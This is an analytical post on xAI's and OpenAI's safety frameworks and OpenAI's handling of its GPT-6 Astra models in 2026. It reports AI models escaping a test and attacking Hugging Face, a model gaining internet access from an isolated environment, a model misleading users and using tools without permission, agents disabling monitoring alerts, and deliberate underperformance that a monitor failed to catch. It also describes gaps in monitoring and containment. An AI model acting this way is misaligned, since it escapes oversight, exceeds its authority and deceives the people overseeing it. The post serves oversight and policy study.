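xAI's description of hacking risk changed strikingly in six months. In December, xAI wrote that its models remained below a human professional at offensive hacking. In June, xAI wrote that frontier models could already do "highly advanced software engineering" and give attackers meaningful help. Skill in software engineering also makes a model useful for AI research, yet this was when xAI dropped its plan to measure how much of its own research AI was doing.

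xAI's June framework fits poorly with SB 53, which requires a developer to address extensive internal use of its models and the risk that a model gets around oversight during that use. xAI might argue that its general promise about "use" is enough, or that the December framework still applies in California. The two documents have the same title, and xAI doesn't explain how they relate.

### The test case at xAI

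The December framework would require xAI to review the model's catastrophic risks before using it extensively. After the review, xAI could continue to train the model and let it do most of the company's research. The rest of the December text would restrict the model no more than the August text did.

Under the June framework, xAI would have to decide whether the model's systemic risks were acceptable. If it decided they weren't, it would have to stop training and using the model until it had reduced them. This is an improvement, since the August and December texts had no rule that could have required this.

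But the June text doesn't require xAI to treat the model's research ability as a risk. xAI could measure the model's honesty, test it in a sandbox, conclude that the risk of losing control was acceptable, and then use it for the company's research. A regulator could ask for evidence of the assessment, because xAI promises to document the results. The regulator would find it much harder to show that the conclusion was wrong, because xAI has published no standard for loss of control to judge it against.

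## How OpenAI applied its Critical clause to GPT-6 Astra, July to October 2026

OpenAI was the first developer to declare that one of its own models had crossed a threshold for halting development. On 1 September 2026, it rated GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused some training and internal work that summer but never announced a complete halt to Astra's development, and it began releasing the model on 3 September.

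### Whether an earlier model had already crossed the line

In July, two OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and had rated High in cybersecurity. The other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Under version 2, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.
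- It can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Several experts Nolan interviewed for Fortune thought the July attack might meet this definition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label and whether it would have Critical safeguards before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but a spokesperson promised a technical report once the company had finished its review.

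Johnson acknowledged that OpenAI could point to the phrase "all severity levels", which might require a more serious kind of flaw than the ones the models had used. But the phrase appears only in the first condition. The second condition fits the attack better because the models reportedly worked for days without guidance. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face was not a well-defended target.

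OpenAI later said that its normal safeguards, which were off during the test, would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about the models customers use, but the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI called Astra the first model to be rated Critical, so it never publicly gave the unreleased model that rating. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model by September. Deactivating the model went further than halting its development, but it also let OpenAI avoid applying the clause to it.

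Johnson also revived February's dispute over whether High models need misalignment safeguards if they lack long-range autonomy, arguing that the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had such autonomy. OpenAI has since disclosed that its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and did not cover every test in which a model used tools. Version 2 requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention testing. OpenAI may therefore have complied with the text of Version 2 even though it didn't discover the attack until about a week later.

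### What stopped in August

The main training stage that OpenAI paused was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for doing them well. The table shows how each step from July to October affected development, internal use and release.

| Date | Development | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Two-week pause in RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Pause in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; runs then resumed one by one | Astra delayed |
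| 7 August | Pause in Astra training that missed new security requirements | Pause in other Astra work that missed them | Astra still delayed |
| 18 August | Largest planned RL run on hold; smaller runs continuing | Many Astra workloads still paused | Astra still delayed |
| 28 August | Large run restarted; some small experimental runs on hold | No change announced | Astra still delayed |
| 1–3 September | No new pause | Allowed, with monitoring and alignment tests | Astra released, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to selected testers |
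| 20 September to 1 October | Pause in training and evaluating the most capable models | Pause wherever those models used tools | No pause announced |
| 28 September | Work on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model to continue | No limit announced | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |

OpenAI first described its concerns about Astra on 7 August. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Other internal activities continued, with automated monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

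The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said these steps followed the framework's rules for such a capable model. OpenAI had voluntarily told the US government that it would delay the release, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It was still delaying its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to study its models' behavior and test its safeguards. A "significant number" of Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Other research and work on customer products continued, Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two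 weeks* (2026).

The two-week pause probably had little to do with the Critical clause. OpenAI described it in the past tense on 18 August, which suggests that it had started by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused the training after the attack to make its systems more secure. The steps it took because of Astra's own abilities were narrower and mainly affected workloads that did not meet the new requirements.

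OpenAI delayed Astra itself and also held back the run for future versions of Astra until 28 August, although it didn't say that its framework required this.

### The designation and release

Some of the most direct evidence for a Critical rating came from tests by OpenAI's own experts. They tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended, without giving it ideas or directions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It needed 29 hours to break through a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 for the official version.

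An outside test by the security company Irregular was less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used this result to argue for a High rating, so it deserves some credit for choosing Critical.

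OpenAI also chose Critical when the rating would have little effect on its work. The large training run had restarted four days earlier, and OpenAI had already decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. If it had chosen Critical on 7 August, it would have had to explain why some work on Astra was continuing.

OpenAI initially gave full access to Astra's hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Everyone else got a version that refused more requests. A spokesperson told Forlini that the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pauses after Hugging Face and partly because OpenAI spent extra time on safety.

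### The second pause

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI's monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune. OpenAI stopped the training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work involving its most capable models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

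This pause was broader than anything OpenAI had announced in August. It stopped both training and employees' use of tool-using agents, even for models that met the August security requirements. OpenAI paused because its containment had failed, not because a model had reached a capability threshold. A containment failure is much easier to recognise than a Critical level of ability.

Customers seem to have been less affected than staff. OpenAI added two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September, and a week later it added a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. It therefore appears to have expanded its products while its own employees couldn't use its most capable models with tools. Safety frameworks usually do the opposite, restricting release but not internal use.

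OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit the 11-day count. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI made repairs and cut off internet access for frontier training.

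Outsiders have only partial evidence that the repairs worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood found serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, but they did their review earlier in the year, so their findings don't show that OpenAI resumed too soon.

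### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools, without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

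OpenAI called this decision separate from the training pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. It affected only the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that OpenAI would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 and train it further by rewarding the right behaviour. That is a reasonable way to correct a model, but it means development continued.

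Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The faults she described would be at least as serious in a research agent with access to training code. OpenAI had begun requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before broad internal use, but it did not announce whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed them.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Forlini said the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September never mention the halt clause. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote instead that a Critical model needs stronger safeguards "during development and before release", which matches the framework's general rules on safeguards.

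Whether the clause required a halt depends on when it took effect and what could end it.

| When the halt would begin | What would end it | What OpenAI would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical | Specifying safeguards | Nothing, since it had already specified them |
| 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Specifying safeguards | Halt for up to 11 days, or not at all if its first list of controls was enough |
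| 7 August | Having safeguards in place | Halt until about the end of August, unless it could secure each workload separately |
| July, if the attack showed Critical ability | Having safeguards in place | Halt for a month or more |

The reading in the first row follows the text most literally. The clause applies when a model "reaches" Critical, and failing to rule out that a model has reached Critical is not the same as finding that it has. On this reading, OpenAI complied with the clause without having to stop.

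But OpenAI doesn't usually wait for certainty. It rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, though it noted that further laboratory studies might change its mind. Had it taken the same approach to hacking, it would have designated Astra Critical on 7 August. It instead made that designation 25 days later, and any halt that depended on it could not begin until the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI never published a dated standard for its Critical safeguards, so exactly when it specified them is also unclear. On 7 August it listed controls it was introducing, such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. It did not explain what safeguards a Critical model needs until 1 September, when it said they should guard against people misusing the model and against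 the model taking harmful actions by itself.

OpenAI was stricter than the literal clause in one respect. The clause would have let it restart everything as soon as it had written down the requirements, but it kept many workloads paused until they met them, as the framework's sections on safeguards during development seem to demand.

The main weakness in OpenAI's approach is that it treated safeguards as something it could complete one workload at a time. This is consistent with the general rules, since a secured training run does have safeguards, but it is much harder to reconcile with a promise to "halt further development". A company that continues every run it considers secure hasn't halted. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) similarly said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

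OpenAI also decided what counted as secure. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards for Astra's launch, and its leadership decided that they were sufficient. Less than three weeks later, the research model reached the internet. That is strong evidence that OpenAI had overestimated its containment, although the quick alert suggests that its monitoring worked that time.

In April 2025, OpenAI planned to add Critical safeguards to its framework before any model reached that level, but it did not. On 18 August 2026, it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI released Astra before finishing the rewrite. The company therefore worked out what a Critical model needed while it was already training one, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the result with.

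OpenAI probably complied with the wording of the clause, mostly because the wording is easy to satisfy. Calvin and Forlini understood the clause to mean that OpenAI had to stop developing the model until adequate safeguards existed, and OpenAI did not do that.

### What this suggests about AI self-improvement

OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement, so it has not yet had to apply the halt clause to a model that can take over its research. The Astra case still provides some evidence of how OpenAI might act if it had to. The company delayed expensive training and a major release for weeks, partly because of what a model might do inside the company. It also took on ongoing monitoring, which it estimated used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

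The same approach would be much less effective against automated research. Isolating a model protects other people's computers from it, so a model with dangerous hacking skills can reasonably return to work once its environment is secure. With a research agent, the danger comes from the work OpenAI has asked it to do. If the model in the test case reached Critical, OpenAI could secure every workload by perfectly sealing the model's environment and monitoring everything it does, and still let it carry on designing its successor at the same pace.

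It would also be harder to tell when a model had crossed the threshold for self-improvement. A browser's maker can confirm whether an attack on the browser works. The system card lists five evaluations for self-improvement, including fixing bugs in research code and training small models. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which was below the score that would have suggested a High rating. None of the five directly measures whether a model is a superhuman researcher or whether OpenAI's research has become five times faster, which are the two signs of Critical. The card reports outside tests of Astra's abilities in biology and hacking, but none for self-improvement.

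A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a programming benchmark and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught none of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It found no sign that Astra would do this without being told to. But OpenAI had previously used the same benchmark to assess self-improvement, so a model that decided to underperform could appear to be below the threshold. The pace of research would be harder to fake, so it is worth measuring even though it gives a late warning.

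OpenAI might also face less outside pressure over a research agent that it kept in-house. The Hugging Face attack had made the company's internal testing a public issue, and OpenAI had to publish a system card for Astra because it was preparing to sell the model. An in-house agent might cause no visible incident and have no launch date. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra almost four weeks before release, and it might disclose concerns about an in-house agent too, but it would have fewer reasons to.

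A pause would also sacrifice more progress. If research were running at five times its 2024 pace, a two-week stop would lose as much progress as ten weeks of research produced in 2024, or half a generation by OpenAI's example. A competitor with a similar agent could use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

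## OpenAI's rules for internal use and self-improvement, July to December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a rating below High for AI self-improvement, and three days later announced that it had built an "automated research intern". In November 2026, it rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High. Between July and December, OpenAI also introduced several checks on training and internal use, which it described in system cards, guidelines and blog posts. It does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it was working on.

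### The research intern

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI claimed to have reached this goal in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

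OpenAI published several measures of how its research staff used agents, but it did not name a test that a system must pass to count as an intern.

| Measure | OpenAI's figure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on agents | More than $600 a day for the median researcher, at the prices customers pay; more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Spending is not output |
| Running time | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August | An agent's hour may be worth less than a person's |
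| Experiments per active experimenter | The most since tracking began in January 2025 | Computing power also grew |
| Requests for technical help | Fewer posts in one of the main internal support channels | Fixing infrastructure is only part of research |
| Success on researchers' tasks | Generally rose from January to July | An AI system judged the results, and OpenAI left out uncertain ones |

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the running time measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It comes to about 25 hours of agent time per researcher for an eight-hour workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock. If an agent's hour were worth a person's, OpenAI's total labour would have been 4.1 times its human labour, close to the fivefold pace in its Critical threshold.

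OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures, because computing power is limited and people would spend more time on the tasks hardest to automate. None of the measures compares the pace of research with its pace in 2024, so outsiders can't use them to check how close OpenAI is to the Critical threshold.

People still did much of the steering. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range needed at least one human intervention. That figure includes older models, and an intervention could be a brief clarification or a rescue. But the definition of an intern also covers tasks that take several days, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. People set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up or pause a system.

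The claim is modest, because an intern that works "under human direction" can need frequent help, and OpenAI didn't claim that its agents could run a research programme. In another September post, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it was safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

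### Why the intern did not count as High

To reach OpenAI's High threshold, a model must help researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. An intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, so Astra could perform like an intern without reaching High. Its test results also supported the rating below High, since it fixed too few of the real bugs from OpenAI's experiments.

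However, OpenAI based Astra's rating on tests of separate tasks and the intern claim on records of agents working across the company. The records fit the High threshold better, because the threshold is about a model's effect on researchers. At $600 a day, the median researcher would use about $150,000 worth of agent time over 250 working days. That doesn't prove the agents were worth as much as an engineer, and serving them may have cost OpenAI much less. But OpenAI thought agents were "meaningfully accelerating" its research, and the usage records could have helped it explain why the effect still fell short of High.

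The same system might get a different rating under Microsoft's framework. Microsoft's High level covers models that can work alone on a range of tasks that take a person several days, and recover from complex errors. OpenAI's intern meets the length requirement, but an agent that needs a person to step in is closer to Microsoft's Medium level.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. It rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra High in self-improvement, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reported. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes five tests of self-improvement.

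| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version |
| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
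| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve a trained model at a given task, with limited time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Build a model from competition data, which OpenAI then ranks against reference solutions |

These tests have clear scores, and the NanoGPT task is close to real AI research because a faster training method could be useful. But the tests don't measure either sign of Critical, or how much a model helps a whole research department, which defines High. A model might be excellent at shortening a training run but poor at deciding which run is worth doing.

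Mowshowitz called the improvement on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He thought the five tests were good enough when combined with experience from internal use, though they didn't give a great picture. He praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High. He also noted that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a low score on these tests less reassuring.

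The rating of Sol is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, many employees use Sol as their default model, and it scores within half a point of Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. A slightly weaker model that researchers can run five times as often for the same money might speed up their work more than the stronger one. High is defined by impact, so a low price should count towards that rating. However, Sol might still be much worse than Astra at the hardest research tasks, which a general programming benchmark would not reveal.

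OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach High in self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier. OpenAI would not necessarily have announced it, because in version 2 of its framework it promises to publish findings only for major deployments.

The framework's entry for High self-improvement requires only protections against theft. OpenAI added further safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra, including more monitoring and stronger containment during training and testing, although the model's Critical cyber rating required safeguards anyway. Its system card describes how a research agent could make later models less safe by corrupting test results or training data in ways that look like ordinary work. It also covers an agent that obtains passwords or model weights. Both cases involve actions the researchers did not authorise.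 But OpenAI originally tracked self-improvement partly because research might become too fast to follow, which could happen even if the agent did only what it was told.

### New limits on employees' access

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one that can work on a task for a long time. The pause restricted internal use in the strict sense, because it took a working tool away from staff. On the same day, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with more restrictions.

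With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a regular procedure before employees could use a model widely. According to the Astra system card, a model first had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, then go through a period of restricted deployment before OpenAI made it more broadly available as a coding agent. This procedure addresses a gap in OpenAI's first framework, which had no separate rule for employees' use of a model, even one rated Critical.

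OpenAI said its framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's ability to hack and to act autonomously. It didn't cite AI research as a reason, so a model that was as good at AI research but poor at hacking might not require these safeguards.

Restricting one model may also do little to slow research. In the week after OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that other models originally had about 2.9 times the Astra-class allocation, and that the Astra-class share fell from about a quarter of the total to a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

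OpenAI acknowledged that researchers seemed to have moved their work to other models. The figures cover only one week and one kind of training, and work on weaker models may be less valuable. But they are good evidence that a halt meant to slow AI development needs to cover all of the company's research, because stopping only the most capable model leaves its computing power free for other research.

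### Safety cases before training

On 29 September, during its second training pause, OpenAI published guidelines for structured arguments called safety cases. Under the guidelines, a developer should write a safety case before starting reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists them as the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

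The vetoes would be a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can only make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. They come close to what Mowshowitz argued for in 2023, that several groups should have to agree before any risky step. All the reviewers would still work for the company that wants to train the model, but any one of them could stop a run.

One guideline particularly relevant to automated research is that developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading another model's answers. If OpenAI found in October that a model had been inserting errors into its work since July, it could use good records to identify which other models had learned from that work, then repair or discard them.

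The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. They don't require a safety case before employees use a finished model for research. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify them. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun implementing the recommendations. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would be far better than what companies were doing.

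### Three stages and a review between them

OpenAI gave its fullest account of internal use on 18 November, in a post that divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

The review before internal deployment matters because the model's access increases at that point. During training, OpenAI keeps frontier models away from the live internet and relies heavily on sealed environments, since it can't yet be sure how a model will behave. Once staff use the model, they can give it access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. It has also built a control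 that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

This is the clearest barrier to internal use that OpenAI has described, and neither of its Preparedness Frameworks had an equivalent. But its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which makes the group's involvement optional. The division between stages is also unclear, because OpenAI's research stage includes using models in sealed environments as well as training and testing them. A model that designed experiments for its successor in such an environment might count as still being in research, and so might never need the review for internal deployment.

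### Commitments and descriptions

OpenAI's statements differ in how firmly they bind the company.

| Statement | What OpenAI said it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Protect a High research model from theft; halt development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | A commitment, which OpenAI can revise |
| *Research acceleration* | Slow or stop development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable | A public promise that depends on OpenAI's judgement |
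| GPT-6 Astra system card | Test alignment and restrict access before broad internal use | A description of its practice for Astra models |
| Safety-case guidelines | Review training runs, with a veto for each senior reviewer | Recommendations that OpenAI is putting into practice |
| November account of the three stages | Review a model before it advances | A description of current requirements |

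A description of current practice can still create some legal risk. If OpenAI claimed to review every model before internal use but didn't, it might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could probably stop the reviews without violating that ban if it updated the description. SB 53 also requires a public justification for changing a framework, but that rule would not clearly apply to a blog post.

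OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It appears not to have published the new version by early December. Its *Safety Systems* page lists the safety-case guidelines, a framework for reporting misalignment and other new documents. These may eventually become part of the new framework.

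### A proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed two principles for the industry, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. The first is that shared standards would limit how far AI systems could exceed human abilities, and these limits could change as safety methods improved. The second is that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set threshold.

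The second principle is stricter than the halt clause in version 2, under which a halt can end once OpenAI has specified safeguards. The principle would require proof before the model crossed the threshold. But it is only a proposal, and OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Pachocki acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious for automated research, because such methods could make a model a much better researcher without changing its perplexity.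 Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which it calculated on its own internal code.

### Outside assessors

On 12 September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for the first phase of what it calls embedded assessments. Depending on their task, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and speak with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

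| Assessor | Subject | Connection with internal use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Examines whether models have attempted this during internal use | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Mostly indirect; a broader study of monitoring was still under negotiation | Covers one run in the first phase |
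| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Includes some unreleased models | Six weeks; no public results on models used only in-house |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Indirect | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most relevant assignment, which is to publish one report on training and another that covers internal deployment. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information it learned only from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

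Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access was nothing like an employee's. They can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought METR's assignment was extremely narrow, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.

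Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI had reportedly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, so they may have a grievance. They had also seen firsthand how the company handled outside evaluators.

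Some limits are reasonable in a first phase, since assessors could leak trade secrets or details that would help a thief. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, with more access. But the limit on whom assessors can talk to is harder to justify, because employees often know about problems that nobody has put in a report. None of the four assignments includes checking OpenAI's self-improvement ratings or the pace of its research, so OpenAI would still be the only judge of whether a research agent had reached Critical.

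### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day the company signed the agreements. The complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke California's Unfair Competition Law by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office says the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

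Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety practices. His office told the L.A. Times that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the disputed practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

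Press accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim under SB 53. That law might have been less useful to Bonta because it provides for limited fines and he wants court orders. He would also have had to show that OpenAI broke its own framework or one of the law's reporting rules. A public nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, so vague wording in a framework gives OpenAI less protection.

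The complaint also covers internal use, citing OpenAI's disclosure that agents deployed in-house could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI has described one case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and turned them off. If that account is right, the agent misunderstood an instruction and wasn't trying to hide, but it still removed a safeguard that OpenAI relied on.

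OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The state, however, alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

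If California wins, companies may have a legal duty to test models safely even when their frameworks don't promise it. But the case relies on harm and danger to people outside OpenAI. A similar case would be much harder to bring against a company whose in-house agent was doing AI research very quickly but hadn't broken into anything.

### The test case at OpenAI in December 2026

OpenAI would almost certainly give the in-house research model in the test case a High rating for self-improvement, since the company has already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating. It would rate the model Critical only if the model were a superhuman researcher or had kept research at five times its 2024 pace for several months.

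If OpenAI followed its new guidelines, it would write a safety case before the model's reinforcement learning, and any of the senior reviewers could block the run. The model would then need a safety review before employees used it for practical work. If OpenAI treated the model like Astra, the model would also have to pass alignment tests and start with restricted access. These protections are much better than those OpenAI described in 2025, and they could catch a model that sabotages its work or ignores its instructions.

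A well-behaved model would probably pass, and OpenAI could then let it design experiments, write training code and analyse results for its successor. The successor would need its own safety case, but none of the new rules limits how much of the research a model may do or how quickly one generation may follow another. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it hasn't said what speed of research would be too fast.

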